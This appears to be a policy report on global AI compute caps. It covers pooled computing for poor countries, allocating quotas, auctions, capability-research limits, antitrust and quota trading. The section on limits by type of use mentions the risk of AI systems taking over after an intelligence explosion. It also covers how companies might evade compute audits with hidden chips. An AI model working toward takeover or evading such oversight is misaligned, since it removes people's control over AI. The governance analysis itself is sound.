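Proposals for international AI centres differ in whether they aim to spread access or to concentrate dangerous work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would inspect AI development and promote shared access to its benefits. It also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes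 that only one international facility be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Neither joint project would by itself give countries such as Malawi or Peru a fixed number of computing hours.

A 2024 UN advisory report recommended a network of centres offering compute, data and training, and later proposals include Guterres's fund and the regional pools suggested in Barbados. The projects under way are more modest. Whitehead (2026), in *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*, reports that the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, signed a partnership in October that prioritises access to compute in Africa. Sabin (2026), in *UN agency and DFINITY launch soverign AI pilots for governments*, reports that another UN agency is running pilots with DFINITY, a Swiss foundation, to help governments build AI services without the largest cloud companies.

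China has created the largest new organisation, but so far it is only a forum. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi Jinping's specific promise to developing countries that week was 5,000 training places over five years, China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. In September he offered to lead an "open-source zone" for AI among the BRICS countries, according to Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) describes cooperation on language models and a separate cloud platform for digital skills and industry. Neither plan commits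 China to a particular amount of computing power.

Only Europe has put billions of euros into shared machines. The January regulation raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC from about €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion, and participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. The European Commission also plans up to five gigafactories with roughly 100,000 advanced chips each. These would be very large for a public project, but they are meant mainly for European users.

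### A pool holding 5% of the cap

Suppose the cap is 20 million H100e and the treaty puts 5% of it, or 1 million H100e, into pooled centres for developing countries other than China. These countries have about 5.5 billion people. The centres allocate half their computing time by population and half through reviewed applications. Malawi, a low-income country with about 22 million people, has 0.4% of the eligible population, so it gets the equivalent of 2,000 H100e running all year from the first half. If its researchers also win 0.4% of the reviewed half, the total is 4,000. If they win a tenth of that share, the total is 2,200.

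| Arrangement | Malawi's share in H100e | Cost of the chips to Malawi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quota based on existing holdings | close to 0 | none |
| Quota from a 5% reserve, split equally among 134 states | 7,500 | $255 million |
| Quota from a 5% reserve, split by population | 4,000 | $136 million |
| Quota from the whole cap, with equal weights for holdings, population and GDP | about 18,500 | about $630 million |
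| Computing time from the pool | 2,000 to 4,000 | depends on who pays |

The equal-weight formula gives Malawi its largest quota, but if its government could spend $10 million on chips, it could buy only about 290 H100s at their launch price, whichever quota it had. The guaranteed half of the pool would give it 2,000 H100e, seven times as much. Malawi could also save up its hours and use 24,000 H100e for one month instead of 2,000 for a year, which no national centre it could afford would allow. If each H100e produced 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, 2,000 of them could generate about 8,000 tokens a day for every Malawian, or a dozen pages of text.

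A million H100s for the shared centres would cost $34 billion at launch prices, roughly twenty times CERN's annual budget, and need about 1.3 gigawatts of power. If countries shared the cost of the chips by income, as CERN's members do, Malawi would owe only about $3 million. The United States would owe $8.5 billion, even with its contribution capped at a quarter, for machines its own citizens couldn't use. If the pool had only the $3 billion at the top of Guterres's range, Malawi's guaranteed share would shrink to about 180 H100e. A treaty could avoid most of the construction by requiring large quota holders to provide 5% of their machines' time, but companies would then bear the cost and would surely resist.

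### Low use, privacy and dependence

Low-income countries might leave much of their computing time unused, as they have left many seabed sites and orbital positions. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that governments with high debts should focus on helping businesses adopt AI productively rather than on costly industrial policies. This argument favours shared machines over national ones, but it also implies that computing time would be of little use without skills and customers. Small trial allocations can help beginners. EuroHPC offers them alongside its large grants, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

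A pool can at least lend unused hours to someone else the same day, which is impossible with a quota for chips that nobody has bought. But India, Brazil and other countries with more researchers could end up using most of the guaranteed half as well. Letting countries save unused hours for a year or two would protect late starters, provided the pool limited how many hours they could claim at once.

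Privacy is a harder problem, because governments may not want to send tax or health records to a centre in another country. Encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but a computer must normally decrypt it to process it. Some chips can keep data hidden from the operator during processing, but users must then trust the chip's maker. Inspectors would also want to know whether anyone was training a forbidden model. Belfield describes a partial solution in which auditors randomly test whether chips are running undeclared training, without seeing the content of the computation. Governments could keep their most sensitive work at home on small machines, such as the 16 H100e that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

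The strongest objection to giving countries only computing time is that they would depend on the pool that provides it. A country that owns chips can keep using them for several years after a quarrel with its supplier, while a country that uses a pool could lose access overnight. Running a data centre also trains engineers, who might otherwise leave the country. But for a country that can't afford many chips, the realistic alternative to a pool is usually an American or Chinese cloud company, which gives it no vote and can end the contract. Once a country had enough money and electricity, which India may have already but Malawi may never have, a treaty could let it convert part of its guaranteed time into a chip quota.

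## Dividing a national allowance among companies, government and researchers

Most AI chips belong to companies, unlike the warships of 1922, which belonged to governments. A government that accepted a national compute quota would therefore have to divide it among companies, public bodies and researchers, and decide what a share allows its holder to do.

### Owner, cloud provider or customer

Several companies can have a claim to the same chip. An investment fund may own it, a cloud company such as CoreWeave may operate it, and a developer such as OpenAI may rent it. A law that required all three to hold quota for the chip would count it three times, so legislators would have to choose which company must hold the quota.

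Chip owners would be the easiest to check, because regulators could compare their purchases with the chip makers' sales records. But whoever holds the quota also gains from the scarcity that the cap creates. Suppose a cap raises the rent of an H100 by 50 cents an hour, or about $4,400 a year. The chip's owner collects that extra rent if it holds the quota. If the customer holds the quota instead, cloud companies with idle chips will compete for its business, and it can choose the one that charges least. OpenAI uses computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, so holding the quota itself would be worth about $7.4 billion a year to the company.

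One argument for giving the quota to cloud companies is that they already know which customer is using each chip. But they could then decide how much compute their competitors get. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while developing rival models.

Cloud providers have millions of customers, most of whom use very little computing power. A government could give quotas only to customers whose use exceeds a threshold, but a developer could stay below it by splitting its work among several accounts. A mixed system might work better, in which the chips' owner is legally responsible for having quota for every chip it runs, and large customers can obtain quota themselves and transfer it to the owner along with their work.

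### Free quotas and windfall profits

Large companies would object least to grandfathering, which would give them free quotas based on the computing power they already hold. If the cap were no lower than current holdings, nobody would have to switch off a working data centre. The EU started its carbon market in much the same way in 2005, when governments had to give power stations and factories at least 95% of their emission permits for free.

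Electricity prices rose anyway. A power company could sell any permit it didn't use, so emitting another tonne of carbon dioxide cost it the market price of a permit, even if the permit had been free. Companies added that cost to their prices. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch power companies passed on between 60% and 100% of it. In 2008, analysts at Point Carbon estimated that power companies in five countries would make between €23 billion and €71 billion in windfall profits from 2008 to 2012.

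AI companies would probably gain in the same way. A cap would limit the supply of compute, so customers would bid up the price whether or not the companies had paid for their quotas. At 50 cents per H100e per hour, quota for Google's roughly 5 million H100e would be worth about $22 billion a year.

Free permits don't always produce windfalls. When the United States began limiting sulphur dioxide with tradable permits in 1995, it gave nearly all of them to power companies. State regulators set many of those companies' prices according to their actual costs, so much of the permits' value went to customers instead of shareholders. Regulators don't set cloud computing prices this way, so free permits could give cloud companies a windfall.

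Since 2013 most European power stations have had to buy their carbon permits at auction, with exceptions in some poorer member states. Manufacturers kept many of their free permits because they could threaten to move production to countries without a carbon price. AI companies would surely make a similar threat, but it would be weaker under a worldwide cap because the country they moved to would need quota for their chips too.

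### Auctions and reserved licences

An auction would let the government collect the scarcity value. Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would auction permits to build compute and robots and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). The latter paper likens this to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and says companies would find it harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they would have to pay before they built anything. At 50 cents per H100e per hour, a year's quota for all the compute now in the United States, about 14.4 million H100e, would raise $63 billion, or about $185 per American.

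In an auction, the highest bidder is the company that expects to earn the most from the chips or has the most cash. That company may not be the safest user or the most useful to the public. Governments that auction radio spectrum to mobile phone companies have often reserved some licences for newcomers and small companies, with mixed results.

In 2000 Britain auctioned five licences for third-generation mobile networks and reserved the largest for a company new to the market. Nine newcomers took part, and the auction raised £22.5 billion. The winner of the reserved licence became the network Three, which competed with the older networks for more than twenty years before merging with Vodafone's British business in 2025.

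The American experience was worse. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved a block of mobile licences for companies with annual revenues under $125 million and let the winners pay over ten years. One winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion, could not pay and went bankrupt in 1998. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the FCC had no right to cancel NextWave's licences, and large carriers later bought much of the spectrum. In 2015 the FCC refused two bidders $3.3 billion in small-business discounts because it found that Dish Network, a large satellite company, controlled them.

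AI chips would be out of date long before a court case like NextWave's ended, so a government that reserved compute quota for small companies would need to demand payment upfront and check who controlled each bidder.

Regulators can also limit any one company's share. From 1994 to 2003, the FCC limited how much spectrum one mobile company could hold in an area, and in a 2018 auction Britain capped each company at 37% of usable mobile spectrum. If all of Google's compute counted against an American quota of 14.4 million H100e, it would take up about 35% of the quota, and a 25% limit would force Google to give up 1.4 million H100e. If the government instead counted compute toward whoever uses it, the same limit might not affect Google, because it rents many of its chips to others.

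### Shares for the military, public services and research

Armed forces would be the hardest public users to include, because they don't want to reveal what they have. But if a government left military chips out of its total, its rivals would have little reason to trust the rest of the count. A treaty could require each government to count military chips against its quota without saying what they do. El Capitan, the American supercomputer for nuclear-weapons research, has about 44,000 processors, each about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit calculations, so it would account for about 0.3% of current American compute. The Pentagon also rents compute from commercial clouds, which would count against the military's share only if customers, rather than cloud companies, held the quota.

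Hospitals and tax offices mostly rent compute as well. Their main worry under a cap would be that technology companies could outbid them. A government could give them priority instead of a fixed amount of compute. American law already does this for defence orders, which suppliers must fill before commercial ones.

Researchers at universities and public institutes have very little compute, so grandfathering would give them very small allowances. The table compares some of the largest public systems with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025.

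| Public system | AI chips | Approximate H100e | Share of Google's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 5,400 | 0.1% |
| JUPITER, Germany (EuroHPC) | about 24,000 | 24,000 | 0.5% |
| Government pool, India | 38,000 | at most 38,000, if none is faster than an H100 | 0.8% |
| Equinox, US (due in 2026) | 10,000 | 23,000 | 0.5% |
| Solstice, US (planned) | 100,000 | 227,000 | 4.5% |

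EuroHPC's older machines in Finland, Italy and Spain add roughly 11,000 H100e. Private companies own much of India's pool, and the government pays part of the rent for researchers and start-ups and plans to add 20,000 chips. Britain wants to expand its public research compute twentyfold by 2030, but even twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have only about 2% of Google's 2025 total. The two American machines belong to an Energy Department laboratory. American university researchers can also apply to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that has provided time on government machines and credits donated by companies since 2024.

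Even a 1% research share of current American compute would be 144,000 H100e, about six times the size of Equinox. The government would have to pay $4.9 billion for the chips, at the H100's launch price, or require companies to give researchers time on theirs.

### Limits by type of use

A government could also let companies keep all their chips but limit how they use them. In 2026, AI Futures Project made several proposals of this kind to limit research that makes AI models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that developers spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work. A company that used this compute for capability research would therefore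 be giving that research to competitors, so auditors would not need to judge whether each project was really about safety.

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on improving capabilities. Their example is an invented company that cuts this share to about 19%, slightly above the proposed limit.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
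| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they want governments to use it to set up a longer-lasting policy such as Plan A.

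A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the limit would slow research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to (labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>. If a company cut its research compute from 64% to 15% of its total and kept the same labour, progress would slow to about 52% of its previous speed. The slowdown would probably be larger, because AI systems do part of the labour and the compute they use would count towards the limit. If labour fell as much as research compute, progress would slow to about 23% of its previous speed.

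Unlike a fixed quota for each company, a percentage limit also lets research grow with the company. If a company's compute grew 2.5 times a year, in line with world sales, its capability research would return to its old size about 19 months after the cut from 64% to 15%. Larger companies could also do more capability research. Fifteen percent of Google's compute is 750,000 H100e, while 15% of the compute OpenAI uses is 255,000. If the percentage applied to all of a company's compute, a company that used most of its chips for advertising might not have to cut its research at all. A government could solve these problems by limiting each company's capability research to a fixed number of H100e, but it would then have to divide a total among companies, with the difficulties of grandfathering and auctions.

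Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from capability research or from customers. In Gan's economic model, taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk was lower. That was within one percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also cut capability research. This is only a weak argument against a 15% limit, because the model includes a deadline for every new capability, which rules out a long delay by assumption.

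All these limits would require audits inside the companies. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and with what data. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capability research and other work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An outside auditor would verify the results. Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method would stop a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%.

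Auditors would also have to look for undeclared chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on hidden compute. A government that limited compute by use would therefore still need to count chips, and it would also need a legal right to inspect them. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog objected that the only example of such deep access, which Anthropic gave to the evaluation group METR, is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it once an audit began to constrain its training.

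Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a waiting period. At the end of November he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Longer waits would cause longer delays. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates limits on research compute about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and recommends combining them if politicians would accept both.

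### Why companies can't divide the quota themselves

Companies that agree on shares of the allowance among themselves could break antitrust law, even if a government lets them do so because they know their own needs better than a regulator does. Competitors who agree to limit their output and give each member a share have formed a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to restrict output without asking whether they did any good. EU law has a similar ban, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

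Concern for safety is a poor defence against antitrust claims in the United States. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, so its members should not discuss prices before a client had chosen an engineer. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether less competition would make buildings safer.

A Dutch case is closer to dividing a cap. In 2013 Dutch power companies jointly planned to close five old coal plants as part of a national energy agreement. The competition authority found that the benefits of cleaner air would not make up for higher electricity prices, and the companies dropped the plan. The government later closed the plants by setting efficiency standards they could not meet.

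AI companies already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI progress, a much smaller step than dividing a quota. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower progress, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

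The plaintiffs would accept slower progress if each company chose it alone, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They object to the companies agreeing to slow down, which they say reduces the value of paid subscriptions. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The complaint uses both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

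The case may be hard to win, because American courts require more than similar behaviour or opinions to prove an agreement. If the companies signed a document that gave each a percentage of the permitted chips, the plaintiffs would have that proof.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. Senators had worked on a narrow one earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The administration is hostile to the idea. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

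Antitrust experts are also sceptical. Most of those who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission are also rewriting their general guidelines for cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

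Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For example, the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Officials have to supervise these agreements closely, so companies that used one to divide the quota would not be acting entirely on their own.

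The companies would be safest under a law that has the government set the shares and the companies comply. They could lobby for it together, because American antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government. Even the plaintiffs in the September case do not object to such lobbying.

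## Buying, selling and leasing quotas

No matter how governments divided a compute cap, some holders would want more than their share and others couldn't use theirs. If quotas were tradable, a holder with too much could sell or lease to one with too little, and the total would stay within the cap. Both sides would normally gain. But trade could move compute to a country the negotiators had meant to limit.

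### What a quota market needs

A market in quotas needs a registry, an official ledger of how many units each holder has. A unit might permit its holder to keep one H100e. When one country sells 10,000 units to another, the registry moves them from the seller's account to the buyer's. Inspectors then compare each account with the chips its holder has, so they need a record of chips too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists an international AI chip registry among the options for making compute visible to governments.

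The drafters would have to decide which chips need a unit of quota. AI Futures Project's Plan A uses cap-and-trade, a fixed total with tradable permits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the scheme might have to cover consumer chips too if their production were on course to roughly double.

The treaty must also set how long each unit is valid. New Zealand's fishing law separates a permanent share of the catch from the right to catch a certain weight of fish this year, and owners can sell either one. A compute treaty could do the same, so that a country could lease out its quota by selling this year's units and keeping the permanent share. The price of a permanent unit would depend on the price of a lease. If a one-year lease cost $4,400, the extra rent assumed earlier for an H100, an investor who wanted a return of 14% a year would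 pay about $31,000 for a permanent unit.

Nobody would buy units if breaking the limit were cheaper. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine for running one H100e without a unit would have to exceed $8,800 a year, twice the price of a lease. A government can fine its own companies, but treaty members have few ways to punish a state. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emission limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period. Canada withdrew in late 2011 instead. Point Carbon (2012) estimated that Canada would have been about 500 million tonnes short if it had stayed.

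### Gains from trade and the first allocation

Suppose a buyer with profitable work waiting values a permanent unit at $40,000, and a seller values it at $25,000. If the buyer purchases 10,000 units at $32,000 each, the buyer gains $8,000 a unit, or $80 million, and the seller gains $7,000 a unit, or $70 million. A different price would divide the combined $150 million gain differently without changing the total.

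If the treaty had given those 10,000 units to the high-value holder at the start, that holder would have kept them and the chips would have done the same work. In theory, then, the final use of a tradable quota does not depend on who first received it. Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960, and David Montgomery proved a version for pollution permits in 1972. The first allocation still decides who gets paid, and at $32,000 a unit, 1% of a 20-million-H100e cap is worth $6.4 billion.

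The theory assumes many traders, none big enough to move the price, and low trading costs. It also assumes that every holder sells when the price is above what a unit is worth to it, that buyers can borrow, and that nobody outside a deal cares who ends up with the units.

Compute would meet few of these conditions. Two countries have about four-fifths of it. A hospital system in a poor country might make excellent use of 1,000 chips but be unable to borrow the money to pay for them. Governments also value compute for reasons other than profit. A government that would never have bought a quota might still refuse to sell one it had received, because voters would see the sale as giving up on AI. The first allocation would therefore probably affect where the chips ended up, though less than if trade were banned.

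### Market power

Robert Hahn, an economist then at the California Institute of Technology, worked out what happens when one trader is large enough to move the price. The model in Hahn (1981) has one dominant firm and many small ones that take the price as given. The dominant firm chooses how many permits to use so that

value of its last permit = price + (permits used − permits received) × (rise in price for each extra permit it keeps)

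If the firm receives exactly as many permits as it will use, the last term is zero. A permit is then worth the same to everyone, so no further trade could help. If the firm receives fewer, it has to buy. Because each purchase raises the price of all the others, it buys too few and keeps the price down. If it receives more, it sells too few and keeps the price up.

Market power could have a large effect on a compute cap if the United States traded as a single buyer. Suppose the value of an extra unit starts at $58,000 for the United States and $42,000 for all other countries together, and falls by $400 for each percentage point of the cap that a side already has. In a competitive market, the United States would end up with 70% of the cap, at a price of $30,000, however the quotas were first divided. The table shows the results if it uses its market power instead.

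| Basis of first allocation | US quota received | US use after trade | Price per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 4% | 48% | $21,200 |
| Equal weights for holdings, population and GDP | 34% | 58% | $25,200 |
| Existing holdings | 72% | 71% | $30,300 |

With equal weights, the United States buys 24 points of the cap as a dominant buyer, compared with 36 in a competitive market. The total gain from trade is only a ninth smaller, but the sellers' combined gain falls by 56% while the American gain rises by a third. A poor country that planned to rely on income from selling its quota would therefore have good reason to worry about a dominant buyer.

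In practice, American companies would bid against one another, which would push the price back up unless the government bought quota for all of them. But only a few companies are large, and Hahn shows that a market with two dominant firms is efficient only if each of those firms receives exactly as much quota as it will use.

He also points out that if dominant firms are given their expected use, nobody needs to trade much, so a reliable price is slow to emerge. He suggests giving all firms 80% or 90% of their expected use and auctioning the rest, which makes everyone a buyer. He thinks even a firm with 40% of the market probably could not distort the price in a well-designed auction. But if every country had to buy, poor countries would lose the income that makes a tradable quota attractive to them.

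### AI Cap-and-Trade

The 2026 paper *AI Cap-and-Trade* has the most detailed design for trading AI computation, but its purpose is to save energy and help small companies and academics compete. It covers only the computation that companies use to run finished models for customers. It exempts training on the grounds that a limit on all AI computation would be unrealistic and would harm research. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model without any allowances.

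A governing body would give free allowances each year, in units of electric power, to every company above a certain size. Companies could sell them or save them for later, and would pay heavy penalties for exceeding them. The formula is

allowance = operations the company runs × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

A company that needs half as much power per operation as the benchmark would receive a large enough quota to run twice as many operations as it does now, and could sell the part it didn't need.

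In the paper's model, a company chooses the number of operations x. More operations improve its AI's performance, with the remaining error equal to 1/x<sup>k</sup>, but each one costs a. Without the scheme, the best choice is x = (k/a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>. With it, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b, so the best choice falls to (k/(a + b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>. If k is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the computation, the company runs 29% fewer operations. The number of free allowances a company receives doesn't affect this choice, which is the Coase and Montgomery result again. A company with enough free allowances can end up better off than without the scheme, because it can sell the surplus.

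The model assumes a positive price for allowances instead of deriving one from supply and demand, so its result is weaker than it seems. If every company had more allowances than it needed, there would be no buyers, the price would be zero and nobody would cut back. That could well happen, because the formula gives a company more allowances as it runs more operations. If all companies doubled their use and the benchmark stayed the same, the total number of allowances would double. A treaty meant to limit AI would have to fix that total first.

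Plan A fixes a total for robots and compute. Countries let their production of both grow no more than fourfold a year, according to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the website LessWrong. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the computing power of 5 billion H100 chips, about 350 times the compute now in the United States. Companies can trade their permits freely, and a robot permit costs around $200,000.

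The reviewer expects a higher price and thinks the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China has more robots, so it would object to equal limits per person, while the United States would object to limits based on existing numbers. Companies can trade permits once they exist, but the two governments would still have to agree on how many each country starts with.

### Unused emission rights under Kyoto

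The Kyoto Protocol gave each participating industrialised country one tradable unit for every tonne of greenhouse gas it could emit from 2008 to 2012. The 1990 baseline left the former Soviet bloc with a large surplus of units, known as "hot air". Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012* reports that Ukraine received units for 4.6 billion tonnes and emitted about 2 billion. Carbon Market Watch (2013) put the total surplus across all countries at more than 13 billion tonnes, including 5.8 billion in Russia and 2.6 billion in Ukraine.

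Hardly anyone wanted to buy so much. The United States, which would have been the largest buyer, never joined, and the EU did not let companies use these units in its own carbon market. *The Kyoto-Marrakech System* warned that the price would collapse if sellers offered the whole surplus in a competitive market. Japan's government and companies bought about 44 million units from Ukraine, less than 2% of the Ukrainian surplus, according to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine to return unspent AAU cash to Japan*. A broker reported talks at €3 to €5 a tonne, according to International Business Times' *Governments keep hunting for cheap CO2 credits*. In one of the last deals, Poland sold units to Italy for €4.7 million, and Carbon Pulse calculated that the price might have been as low as €0.24 a unit.

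The trade drew criticism because it let buyers comply without any new emissions cuts by the sellers. In response, some sellers promised to spend the money on environmental projects. Poland said it would use Italy's payment to make schools more energy-efficient. Ukraine had to return money from Japan that it had not spent.

Trade mattered little to the overall result. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that only nine of the 36 countries that fully took part exceeded their emission limits, and that all nine complied after buying units. Together the 36 emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were allowed. The former Soviet bloc's surplus accounted for most of that, but the group would have met its combined target without it.

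A reserved share of a compute cap could create a similar surplus. Poor countries might leave much of that share unused, as they have on the seabed, but if they could sell it, companies in rich countries would use it. The world would then have more AI compute than it would without trade, though still within the cap. Negotiators who wanted to slow AI could set a lower cap to make up for this.

Kyoto also had a rule against overselling. A country had to keep in its account either 90% of its original units or enough to cover five years of emissions at its recent level, whichever was less. Ukraine could still have sold its whole surplus. A similar rule for compute would stop a government from selling units that its own data centres needed and then failing to switch those data centres off.

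### Transfers of production under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals let countries transfer the right to manufacture. It set separate limits on production and on consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country could therefore close its factories, transfer its production rights abroad and keep importing. The protocol calls such a transfer "industrial rationalization" and gives economic efficiency as its purpose. Several small chemical plants running at half capacity cost more than one plant at full capacity.

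The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* originally, in 1987, allowed two countries to transfer production between them only if one of them had made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986. A later amendment allowed any two countries to do so, provided that their combined production stayed within their combined limits. While countries were required to halve their production, the protocol also allowed each to make up to 15% of its 1986 level in addition, to supply developing countries or to rationalise production. A country that had made 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could thus make 50,000 for ordinary purposes and up to 15,000 more for those two purposes.

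The treaty did not require other members to approve a transfer. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, industrialised countries could also transfer consumption rights for a later group of chemicals, and both countries had to report the terms and period of the transfer by the day it took effect. American rules in the *Code of Federal Regulations* let a company obtain production rights from another country if that country's government agreed.

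Separate limits on making and owning chips could also help with compute, because a country could sell its right to make chips without giving up its right to own them. Since Taiwan already makes nearly all AI chips, trade in production rights might concentrate manufacturing there even more. Inspectors would have fewer factories to watch, but a blockade or an earthquake could cut off more of the world's supply.

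### Concentration in fishing

Several countries limit the catch of a fish species and divide it into permanent, tradable shares. Governments usually gave the first shares to boat owners for free, based on past catches. Efficient companies then bought out less efficient ones. Iceland extended this system to most of its fisheries in 1991, and the ten largest companies' share of the quota rose from about a quarter to about half over the next fifteen years or so. The surf clam fishery off the American east coast got tradable quotas in 1990, with no limit on how much one owner could hold. The number of boats there fell from 128 to about 60 within a few years.

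Some of this was intended, since there had been too many boats for the fish. But villages that lost their quota also lost jobs, and young people had to buy quota from established owners who had received it for free.

Limits on how much quota one owner can hold have worked only partly. Alaska's halibut fishery limits each owner to around 1%. This has prevented any company from dominating the fishery, but the number of boats still fell by about two-thirds. Iceland lets no company or group of related companies hold more than 12% of the total quota by value. When the fishing company Brim passed that limit in 2021, it sold quota to its own largest shareholder. A compute treaty with a similar limit would need a strict test of who controls a buyer.

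Alaska also has an encouraging example for poor countries. Since 1992, the US government has reserved part of the Bering Sea catch, now about a tenth, for villages in western Alaska that could not afford large ships. Six organisations manage the quota for 65 villages. At first they mostly leased it to fishing companies from outside the region, then used the income to buy shares in those companies and ships of their own.

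Malawi could try the same with compute. Under the equal-weight formula it would receive about 18,500 units. Leasing them all out at $4,400 each would bring in about $81 million a year, enough to buy about 2,400 H100s at their launch price. Within a few years it could keep some units for its own chips. But Malawi might not receive all the lease income, since much of the money from Tonga's orbital leases went to a private company.

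### Sales to a rival

The main objection to international trade in compute quotas is that a sale can strengthen a military rival. Under the equal-weight quotas, countries outside the four largest blocs hold 35% of the cap. If they sold half of that to China, its share would rise from 15% to 32.5%, close to the American 34%. If they sold it to American companies instead, the United States would hold 51.5%, or 3.4 times China's share rather than 2.3 times. Neither government would spend years negotiating a ratio that other countries could undo with a few sales.

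The price of a unit would not include this harm. In the earlier example, the buyer and the seller together gain $15,000 on each unit. If a third country would pay more than $15,000 per unit to prevent the sale, the sale does more harm than good. The third country could outbid the buyer and leave the units unused, but keeping a rival from buying 1% of a 20-million-unit cap would cost $6.4 billion at $32,000 a unit.

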